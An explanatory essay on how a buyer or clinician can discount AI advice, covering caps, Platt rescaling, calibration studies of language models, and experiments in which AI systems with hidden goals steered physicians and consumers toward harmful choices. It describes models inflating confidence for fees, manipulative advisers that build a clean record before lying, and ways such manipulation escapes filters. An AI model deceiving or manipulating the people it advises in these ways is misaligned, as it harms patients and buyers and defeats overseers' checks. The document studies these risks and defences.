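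The solution is a cap. The buyer gives advice the honest weight of 0.8 up to some recommendation t, and holds the estimate at 0.8t for anything larger. This is the best estimate only if manipulators send r/t − 1 false recommendations for every honest one at each r above t. Those false recommendations must add up to 5% of all advice, which puts t at about 2.6 and the cap at about 2.1. Advice of 4, 8 or 12 now leads to the same estimate of 2.1, or an order of 121 parts. Only the manipulator's strategy differs from the earlier cases, where the best rule was to ignore extreme advice or follow three quarters of it. The share of false advice and the behavior of honest advisers are the same. Dworczak and Smolin's trust region has the same shape, though they reach it by guarding against the worst case.

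The cap in this example is one-sided. A manipulator who wants large orders never recommends a small one, so the buyer can give advice of −8 the full weight it would deserve from an honest adviser. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found a similar asymmetry when investors are unsure of a financial analyst's incentives. Under certain conditions, an honest analyst can credibly report bad news about a company but never good news. They also found that any uncertainty about incentives prevents analysts from conveying everything they know, and that coarse categories like those brokerages use can result. A buyer who knows which way an adviser would lean can discount advice in that direction only, and so loses much less honest information than a buyer who doesn't know.

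If some buyers are gullible, bold claims can become less credible than moderate ones. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, analyzes a sender who may be honest and a receiver who may take every message at face value. A skeptical receiver may respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action. This may be because manipulators who hope to meet a gullible buyer have a reason to name very high numbers, so skeptical buyers learn to trust those numbers least.

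Laplace used this reasoning against a version of Pascal's wager in which witnesses promise an infinite number of happy lives to anyone who obeys a certain command. Even a tiny chance of an infinite reward seems worth taking. He replied that liars have an incentive to promise as much as possible, so a larger promise is less likely to be true. He compared them to a witness who announces that the highest of n numbers was drawn from an urn and who, when lying, names the highest number half of the time. If the witness lies one time in ten, the probability that the announcement is true is less than 1 / (1 + n/20). The expected value of a prize of n is therefore below 20 however large n gets.

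All of this assumes that honest advisers report what they think, but they may not if they know that the buyer discounts their advice. Liu and Sinchaisri's formula for getting around a fixed weight works just as well for an adviser with good intentions. An adviser who sincerely believes that demand will be 200, and who knows that the buyer will move only halfway from 100 toward the recommendation, should recommend 300. If the adviser expects the buyer to consult a second AI as well, the adviser should also adjust the recommendation to offset what the second AI will say. Discounting therefore gives well-meaning advisers a reason to exaggerate, and once they do, an extreme recommendation is weaker evidence of manipulation.

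A manipulator can also mislead without sending anything extreme, as in Fudenberg and Liang's example of a misdirected treatment. The treatment is risky and works for 40% of patients. An AI sees an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Unknown to the decision maker, everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does. The AI falsely reports that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate in the records. The decision maker then treats everyone in the larger group, though none of them need it.

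Limiting extreme probabilities wouldn't catch this, because the AI could avoid an extreme claim like "nobody" by reporting 17.5% for the smaller group and 55% for the larger one. Those figures also average to 40% and lead to the same treatments. Fudenberg and Liang instead propose limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI's attribute singles out 1% of them, no report that fits the records could justify treating the other 99%, so the AI can cause at most 1% of patients to get a treatment they don't need. In some experiments, too, people whom an AI steered noticed nothing odd about its advice.

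### Arguments that are hard to refute

An AI that recommends 300 units can usually supply reasons, and the buyer may be unable to find a flaw in them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) argues that people in this position should often refuse to change their minds.

Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different ancient history, and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Reading other crackpots broke the cycle. Each made a case that seemed unanswerable, but their theories contradicted each other, so most had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that feeling convinced was worthless in this field. If false arguments convince as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and the right response is to keep one's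 prior belief. A small difference hardly helps. If 95% of true arguments and 90% of false ones are convincing, a convincing argument raises a belief from 1% to about 1.05%.

Alexander thinks this is why many people won't let anyone argue them into a belief that sounds weird, and that they are mostly right not to. Otherwise any persuasive politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He applies the rule to himself only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He acknowledges that it can also lead people to reject true claims, since in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. He adds that people who never learn this kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

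*Strong Evidence is Common* (Mark Xu, 2021) gives a reason not to discount every surprising statement. When Xu tells a stranger his name, the stranger's odds that he is called Mark Xu go from perhaps one in a million to about 20 to 1 in favor. The two-word statement therefore provides evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 million to 1, or 24 bits. Looking up a capital city on Wikipedia provides evidence of similar strength. A buyer who capped the effect of every surprising statement would have trouble learning ordinary facts like these. Xu suspects that people who apply Bayes' rule explicitly drift toward middling probabilities because such large ratios feel unreasonable.

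Laplace's urn example explains most of the disagreement. A stranger telling you their name is like a witness reporting that number 79 was drawn, because few people lie about their names, and those who do have a million to choose from. Velikovsky's claims are closer to a report that the white ball was drawn, because anyone selling a false history of the world will make it sound convincing. Both essays are right about their own examples, but neither supports a rule based only on how surprising a claim is.

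One reply to Xu makes a similar point using the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between unlikely and "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people who see one are right to believe it. If the cards come out in perfect order, they should suspect that nobody shuffled, because that would make this order likely. By the same logic, the commenter would believe a man who said he was Mark Xu but would doubt one who said he was Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. For the purchasing system, an order of 300 is unlikely, but it becomes fishy if 300 is also the smallest order on which the supplier pays a bonus. Checking for such a bonus is a better test for manipulation than measuring how far the order is from 100, and the buyer can do it.

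Some statements are weak evidence because liars and honest people make them equally often. *Weak evidence is common*, a response to Xu's essay, gives the example of answering "no" when asked "Are you evil?"

In another reply to Xu, Marcello Herreshoff points out that strong evidence is more common at the start of an inquiry than at the end. Going from one in a million to probable is much easier than going from probable to certain. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, no driver's license can make anyone more than 99.9% sure of who they are dealing with. Likewise, if 5% of AI advisers are manipulative and can imitate everything an honest one would say, no recommendation or argument can raise the buyer's trust above 95%. This is the second version of the mixture model, in which the buyer's best option is to discount everything slightly, and the buyer will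 still sometimes make a very large mistake.

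## How well does a language model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

An adviser that isn't trying to manipulate anyone can still be too confident or not confident enough. If an AI recommends 300 units "with 95% confidence", the buyer can take the 95% literally only if the AI's past claims of 95% were right about 95% of the time. Researchers have tested many language models this way, usually by asking for a percentage with each answer and then checking whether the answers are correct.

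### How to score confidence

Suppose an AI answers four questions. It is 90% confident in the first two answers, and both are right. It is 60% confident in the other two, and only one is right.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score in the example is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.135. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. An AI gets the lowest expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to being correct.

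Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

The AI was 10 points too cautious in the first group and 10 points too confident in the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. ECE doesn't show whether the AI was too cautious or too confident, and it changes somewhat with the choice of groups.

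AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average. The right answers had stated confidences of 90%, 90% and 60%, and the wrong one had 60%, so the AUROC is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83.

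An AI can score perfectly on one of these measures and no better than chance on the other. If it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer, its ECE is zero because its confidence matches its average accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers and can't be used to tell them apart.

### Eighty-seven open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested confidence on unsolved problems. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies shapes using differential equations. It was to include only conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to state its chance for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks.

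The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, two had faulty wording that the model exploited, and three had no clear true-or-false answer. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, or 10.3%. Its average stated chance of solving a problem was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than saying 50% for every problem, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. However, the AUROC was 0.714, which means the model tended to give higher chances to the problems it solved than to those it didn't.

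| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model was far too confident in every band, but it solved a larger share of problems as its confidence rose, except in the last band, which holds a single problem. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible first step as if it were a full proof. For instance, the problem it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

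The model chose the problems that looked most solvable, so the optimizer's curse probably exaggerated its overconfidence. Because of this selection, the study also has no data on forecasts below 50%.

The evidence for the ranking is much weaker than the evidence for the overconfidence. One line of argument settled two of the nine solved problems and another settled three, so only about six of the successes were independent. When the researchers allowed for such links between problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes chance. They also did not hold effort equal across problems. If the model spent more effort on problems it had rated highly, its forecasts would look more informative than they were.

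### Other models and other tasks

Models are not always this overconfident. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models had worse (higher) scores.

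| | Share correct | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The first two models had the best scores and Flash-Lite had the worst. The human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro but had half its Brier score (lower is better). Flash-Lite got more than half of the questions right, but guessing at random and reporting the matching confidence would have scored better. It mostly stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

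The best models were somewhat underconfident on the unknowable questions. Their stated confidence was 25%, which would match blind guessing, but they were right considerably more often. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

Some newer models are underconfident on a harder task. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their probabilities were so low that their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%. By contrast, the model that expected to solve 54 conjectures and solved nine was overconfident,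 though it is closely related to GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference may be that one task was to judge a hypothesis and the other was to predict the model's own success.

Models seem particularly prone to overconfidence when they predict their own success at long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a second copy of the same model to estimate the chance that each solution worked. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of its solutions worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when 22% worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when 27% worked. The estimates were also nearly useless for ranking solutions by how likely they were to work, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026)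 also found GPT-5.1 agents overconfident on all five benchmarks tested, with expected calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

Difficulty explains some of this variation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier science and reading questions, a pattern psychologists have long known in people. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. They compared these probabilities with official life tables. The stated probability rose as the margin widened,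 but by less than the true probability did. For a margin of one year, the stated probability was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, the stated probability was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

### Where the inflation comes from

Much of language models' overconfidence appears to come from the training that turns them into chatbots. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this training. On multiple-choice questions, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.13. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 0.03.

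The same researchers then showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer seemed to be their own, which is the opposite of what flattering the user would produce. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence, and was 8 to 22 points for GPT-5.2.

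A buyer could partly reduce an AI's overconfidence by pasting its recommendation into a new conversation as if someone else had made it. The models' confidence in the four possible answers to a question should add up to 100%. It totaled between 198% and 315% when the answers seemed to be the model's own, and still totaled between 135% and 243% when they seemed to be the user's.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model to state accurate confidence. The training rewards the better answers among those the model produces, so it can reward low confidence only if the model sometimes states it. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of answers. One of them, Qwen3-8B, still clustered its confidence at a few high values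 after training that penalized a bad Brier score. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model first on examples that cover the whole range of confidence evenly. Adding this step lowered the expected calibration error after reinforcement learning from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics, which the model had trained on, and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general reasoning, which it had not. The error on general reasoning was still about twice the error on mathematics.

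### Rescaling compared with capping

A user who cannot retrain the model can still correct its numbers. The usual method is Platt scaling, which takes a stated confidence c and computes

rescaled confidence = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) and σ is the inverse function, which turns the result back into a probability. The user chooses a and b to fit past answers whose outcomes are known. As long as a is positive, a higher stated confidence always becomes a higher rescaled one, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a positive a in all 22 combinations of model and task that it covers.

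A simpler method, temperature scaling, leaves out b and divides the logit by a single number T. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best T for one model's answers to medical questions was about 48, which compressed confidences of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to 62%. But temperature scaling cannot lower a confidence from above 50% to below it, so it could not have corrected the forecasts about the conjectures. Those forecasts were all at least 50%, and no band had a success rate above 37.5%.

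Platt scaling, fitted to the averages of the five bands, gives a = 1.46 and b = −3.14. The table compares the result with a 64% cap, applied here to the stated probability itself. Dworczak and Smolin's doctor would use that limit for an AI with a 75% chance of being honest.

| Average stated chance | Share solved | After rescaling | After a cap of 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 4.8% | 5% | 52.5% |
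| 62.1% | 5.3% | 8% | 62% |
| 72.4% | 17.6% | 15% | 64% |
| 82.5% | 37.5% | 29% | 64% |
| 90.0% | 0% (one problem) | 52% | 64% |

Rescaling lowers the Brier score from 0.351 to about 0.09, while the cap lowers it only to about 0.32. The cap leaves most of the overconfidence because it changes only the highest stated chances, and the lower ones were also much too high. A cap of about 10% would bring the average to the right level, but then all 87 problems would have the same stated chance.

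The cap also removes the differences among the highest stated chances. Suppose a mathematician has time to work on nine of the problems with the model. Rescaling keeps the nine problems with a stated chance of 80% or more at the top of the list, and the model solved three of them. The cap ties all 34 problems with a stated chance of 65% or more at 64%. The model solved six of the 34, so nine chosen at random from them would include an average of 1.6 that it could solve.

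This comparison makes rescaling look better than it is, because it fits and tests the formula on the same 87 problems, only nine of which were solved. The 52% in the last row is extrapolated from the lower bands, and the one problem in that row was not solved. Most of the improvement in the Brier score also doesn't depend on how the forecasts rank the problems, since giving every problem a 10.3% chance would have scored 0.093, almost as good as the rescaled forecasts.

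Rescaling can bring a confidence score's calibration error (ECE) close to zero even when the score barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the rescaled estimates gave little information beyond the overall success rate of about 35%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which covers models that interpret other models' internal states, also found that rescaling brought the ECE close to zero even for the least informative scores. A buyer should therefore check the AUROC before using the AI's confidence to set the order. If it is near 0.5, giving every recommendation the same weight would work about as well.

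A cap on stated confidence can't fix underconfident advice, which needs higher numbers. Igoe and colleagues found that Platt scaling corrected most of the miscalibration in their biology forecasts and, as expected, left the ranking unchanged.

### Where a good record stops helping

All of this assumes that the AI will keep stating its confidence as it did when the user collected the data, but an AI with something to gain may not. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) put a language model in a game where it earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. The user saw only the model's stated confidence before deciding whether to give it the task. In one version, the researchers told the model its true chance of success, so any false report had to come from the incentive. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been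 told it would probably fail.

In another version, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more were right 86.8% of the time outside the game, but answers with nearly the same stated confidence were right 74.0% of the time inside it. A user who corrected the model's stated confidence based on the first set of answers would have expected about 13 wrong answers in 100 inside the game, but would have got 26.

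Refitting the correction to answers from the game would fix the average but could not restore the lost ranking. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points outside the game to 13.9 inside it. In the version with known chances, Arghal and colleagues calculated that the model's false reports made a trusting user lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest AI. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could not have recovered that part.

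The model in the game exaggerated often enough for a pattern to show. A manipulative adviser could instead be honest on every question the buyer is likely to check, build up an excellent record, and then state a false 95% on the one order that matters. No calibration data would reveal this in advance. Asking the AI separately whether it believes its own answer may help, since *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) found that models often report little belief in their deceptive answers. But some models trained to give false answers reported high belief in them. The main advantage of a cap over rescaling is that it needs no record and limits the effect of a false 95%.

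A correction can also fail with an honest adviser when the task changes. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on science questions and overconfident on logic problems, so a correction fitted to the science questions would raise their confidence and make their overconfidence on logic problems worse. Even a small change can matter. In the study of activation oracles, where models had to identify secret words, a correction fitted to ten words worked less well on ten others.

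In a partial exception from biology, Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of the field and tested it on a third. Its probabilities stayed at about the right level, although it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. Half the hypotheses in each area were true, which probably helped, but in a purchasing system the AI may not be right equally often on routine and unusual orders.

This problem is worst for extreme recommendations, because they are rare. The single conjecture in the 90% band is almost no evidence of how often the model is right when it states 90% confidence. Similarly, if nearly all of the AI's past claims of 95% confidence concerned orders close to the plan, their accuracy is poor evidence of how reliable such a claim is for an order of 300.

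## How far can a manipulative AI adviser move people, and does its advice look unusual?

An AI's false claim of 95% confidence does harm only if someone acts on it. In several recent experiments, researchers gave an AI hidden instructions to steer people toward a bad choice and counted how many made it.

The biggest effect was on doctors. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. The physicians worked through cases from the field, making a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment with help from a conversational AI. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician toward correct options and the other to steer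 toward harmful ones.

Across 2,485 targeted decisions, the physicians made a harmful decision 2% of the time with the helpful version and 49% of the time with the adversarial one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. With the adversarial version, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 with the helpful version. Clinical experience gave no clear protection.

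Both versions steered the physicians, so the comparison does not show how they would have done alone. Part of the fall in correct decisions may come from losing good advice. The rise in harmful decisions is harder to explain that way, because that explanation would require physicians to choose harmful options very often without an AI.

An AI with a hidden goal can also influence everyday decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 participants considered either three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four options on a 10-point scale before and after talking with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

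A neutral version of the AI tried to help the participant. A second version had a scoring rule in its prompt: 100 points if the participant ended up preferring one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options, and none for the good one. A third version had the same scoring rule and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three had the results of the participant's personality test.

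On the personal problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral version, 42.3% with the second and 41.5% with the third. On the purchases, they switched in about 60% of cases with either manipulative version. For the neutral version, the preprint gives 35.8% in one place and 28.3% in another. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the paper published in PNAS in September 2026 reports an effect of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems.

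All of these choices were hypothetical. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used real incentives. Participants chose between two providers of the same index fund, one of which was certain to pay out less. Compared with no advice, a chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider, and lowered the share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a commission at stake also steered people, but less. The share who chose the better provider was 13.6 points lower when a chatbot promoted the worse one than when a human did.

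### What the manipulative advice looked like

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering. Physicians who noticed something may have been more likely to avoid harmful decisions, so these 190 may have noticed less than the whole group did. But the other 49 reported something unusual and had still made at least one harmful decision.

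Sabour and colleagues found much the same. They asked participants whether the AI was helpful and counted how many mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked.

| | Neutral AI | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: found the AI helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Personal problems: found the AI helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
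| Personal problems: mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

If 5% of advisers are manipulative, these figures and Bayes' rule imply that a user who notices nothing should lower the probability that their adviser is manipulative only to between 3.6% and 4.7%. This calculation assumes that everyone who noticed a motive mentioned it, so the true probabilities are probably somewhat lower.

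The list of tactics made the AI easier to notice, at least for purchases, and did not reliably make it more effective, so a manipulator has a reason to leave the tactics out. Even the version that had the list mostly avoided tactics that people might find suspicious. It used urgency in 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about personal problems, and made up information in 3.9% and 1.9%. Its most common tactic was making the user feel good, which it did in 30% and 46%.

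The options it promoted were also familiar, since participants had already seen and rated them. One type of harmful product was unusually cheap, had few or no reviews, and was available only by preorder. These warning signs were in the product's description, so a rule that checks only for unusual AI outputs would not cover them.

In the fund experiment, AI and human advisers used similar arguments, often about fees, and gave clear recommendations about equally often. The AI's replies tended to be longer. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, the same model the chatbot ran on, rate how persuasive each conversation was. The AI advisers scored much higher, and this accounted for a considerable part, but not all, of their advantage over humans.

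The fees show how a chatbot could mislead someone with true statements. Each provider takes a fixed commission from every payment and a percentage of the fund at the end, so

final value = (payment − commission) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth of the index

Suppose provider A charges a flat $1 plus 10% of the remainder, and provider B charges a flat $4 plus 4% of the remainder. Someone who pays in $40 each period keeps 39 × 0.9 = $35.10 with A and 36 × 0.96 = $34.56 with B, before growth. A is better for any payment below $49, whatever the market does. A chatbot promoting B can truthfully point out that its percentage fee is less than half of A's. This advice isn't extreme, and following it loses the customer only about 1.5%.

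Some participants in the experiment knew that their chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, but it influenced them as much as the chatbot without a bank behind it influenced others. A financial interest, such as a supplier's bonus, is a better clue to manipulation than an unusual number, yet these participants made no visible use of it, perhaps because knowing about it did not help them work out which provider was cheaper. An automated rule could at least apply the same discount whenever an adviser has something to gain.

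Influence can be even harder to notice when it doesn't come as a recommendation. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people, some of whom wrote essays with an AI that suggested how to continue. The suggestions favored one side of issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Participants' opinions moved toward that side without their noticing, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterward prevented the shift.

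### Wrong advice from an AI with no aim

People also follow bad advice when nobody is trying to mislead them, so it is harder to tell manipulation from error by looking at the result. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat 60 fictitious patients for a fictitious disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, since the drug had the same effect in both groups, but they served no aim of the AI's.

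For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

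| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, their own decisions made the labels look right. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. Physicians had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group to discover the error. A buyer who checks an AI's record can be misled in the same way if the AI's advice affected the outcomes in that record.

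The physicians' mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment, because a typical physician left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, the same proportion as with the drug. Still, Vinas and colleagues caution that the task was artificial. The physicians had no medical histories, and nothing suggested that the AI was experimental, so they had some reason to assume that someone had tested it.

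Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Participants whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

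In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students who were new to diagnosis. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation.

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care physicians resisted an AI's mistakes much better than less experienced users, because they could check its explanations against what they already knew. Barrit and colleagues found no clear benefit from experience. The results may differ because their AI had a target and could try another argument when the first failed.

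The clinicians in the Columbia research also deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. This supports recording people's decisions before they see the advice, as a cap requires. But recording them isn't enough, since participants in Sabour and colleagues' study rated every option before talking to the AI and many still changed their minds.

### Why people's own discounting doesn't protect them

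This seems to conflict with an older finding that people take too little advice. Judge-advisor experiments measure the weight a person gives advice as the fraction of the distance they move from their own estimate toward the adviser's. People usually move less than halfway, which Yaniv and Kleinberger called egocentric discounting in 2000. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Yaniv reported in 2004 that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate, and that people who know more about the subject discount advice more.

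But a falling weight limits the shift only if it falls fast enough. The shift is the weight times the distance, so the weight has to halve each time the distance doubles just to keep the shift constant. Suppose a buyer who plans to order 100 units gives a weight of 0.5 to a recommendation of 200 and 0.4 to a recommendation of 300. The first recommendation raises the order to 150, and the second raises it to 180. Schultze and colleagues' participants also gave more distant advice less weight but shifted further in response to it.

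Conversation may weaken egocentric discounting too. In the classic experiments, participants saw another person's estimate without any reasons for it. A chatbot can give reasons, answer objections and continue for ten turns or more. None of the experiments described here compared an AI's bare recommendation with the same recommendation in a conversation, so it isn't clear how much this matters.

When people choose between options, Oberman's version of the weight is more useful because it is the share of decisions that follow the advice. By this measure, physicians gave the adversarial AI a weight of roughly one half, but a patient whose doctor follows the harmful advice suffers the full harm.

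### What a filter misses and what a cap could limit

A filter for unusual advice would probably have missed much of this manipulation. Most of the affected physicians noticed nothing odd, and the products and funds the chatbots promoted were already on the participants' screens. A filter for high confidence might have caught more, but a manipulator could evade it by sounding less certain.

A cap would limit how far an AI adviser could shift an order, a drug dose or a loan amount, even if the conversation seemed reasonable and no one recognized the manipulation. This is an inference from how caps work, because none of these experiments tested one. They also mostly measured choices between separate options, such as two fund providers or whether to give a drug, where a partial shift is not possible.

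A cap can still limit the numbers behind a choice, such as ratings or probabilities. Suppose a participant rates the good option 7 and a harmful one 6, and a cap allows each rating to change by at most 1 point. The AI can still reverse the ranking by lowering the good option to 6 and raising the harmful one to 7. To rule this out, the cap has to be less than half the gap between the two ratings. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the differences in average ratings between the manipulative and neutral versions of the AI were all less than one standard deviation, but there were large differences in which option people preferred.

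Dworczak and Smolin's doctor, who treats any report above 64% as 64%, is in a similar position. Suppose she orders tests when the chance of illness is above 50%, and her own estimate before seeing the AI's report is 30%. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, a report of 97% taken at face value would raise her estimate to 93%. With the discount, her estimate rises only to 43%, and she doesn't order tests. If she had started at 40%, the discounted report would raise her estimate to 54%, and she would order them. The discount protects her from a false report of illness only when her own estimate is below 36%, so it does little in close cases, where she most wants advice.

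A cap on one number also doesn't limit the adviser's influence on the rest of the decision. An adviser that favors a supplier can recommend 105 units, well within the limit, and spend the conversation arguing for that supplier.

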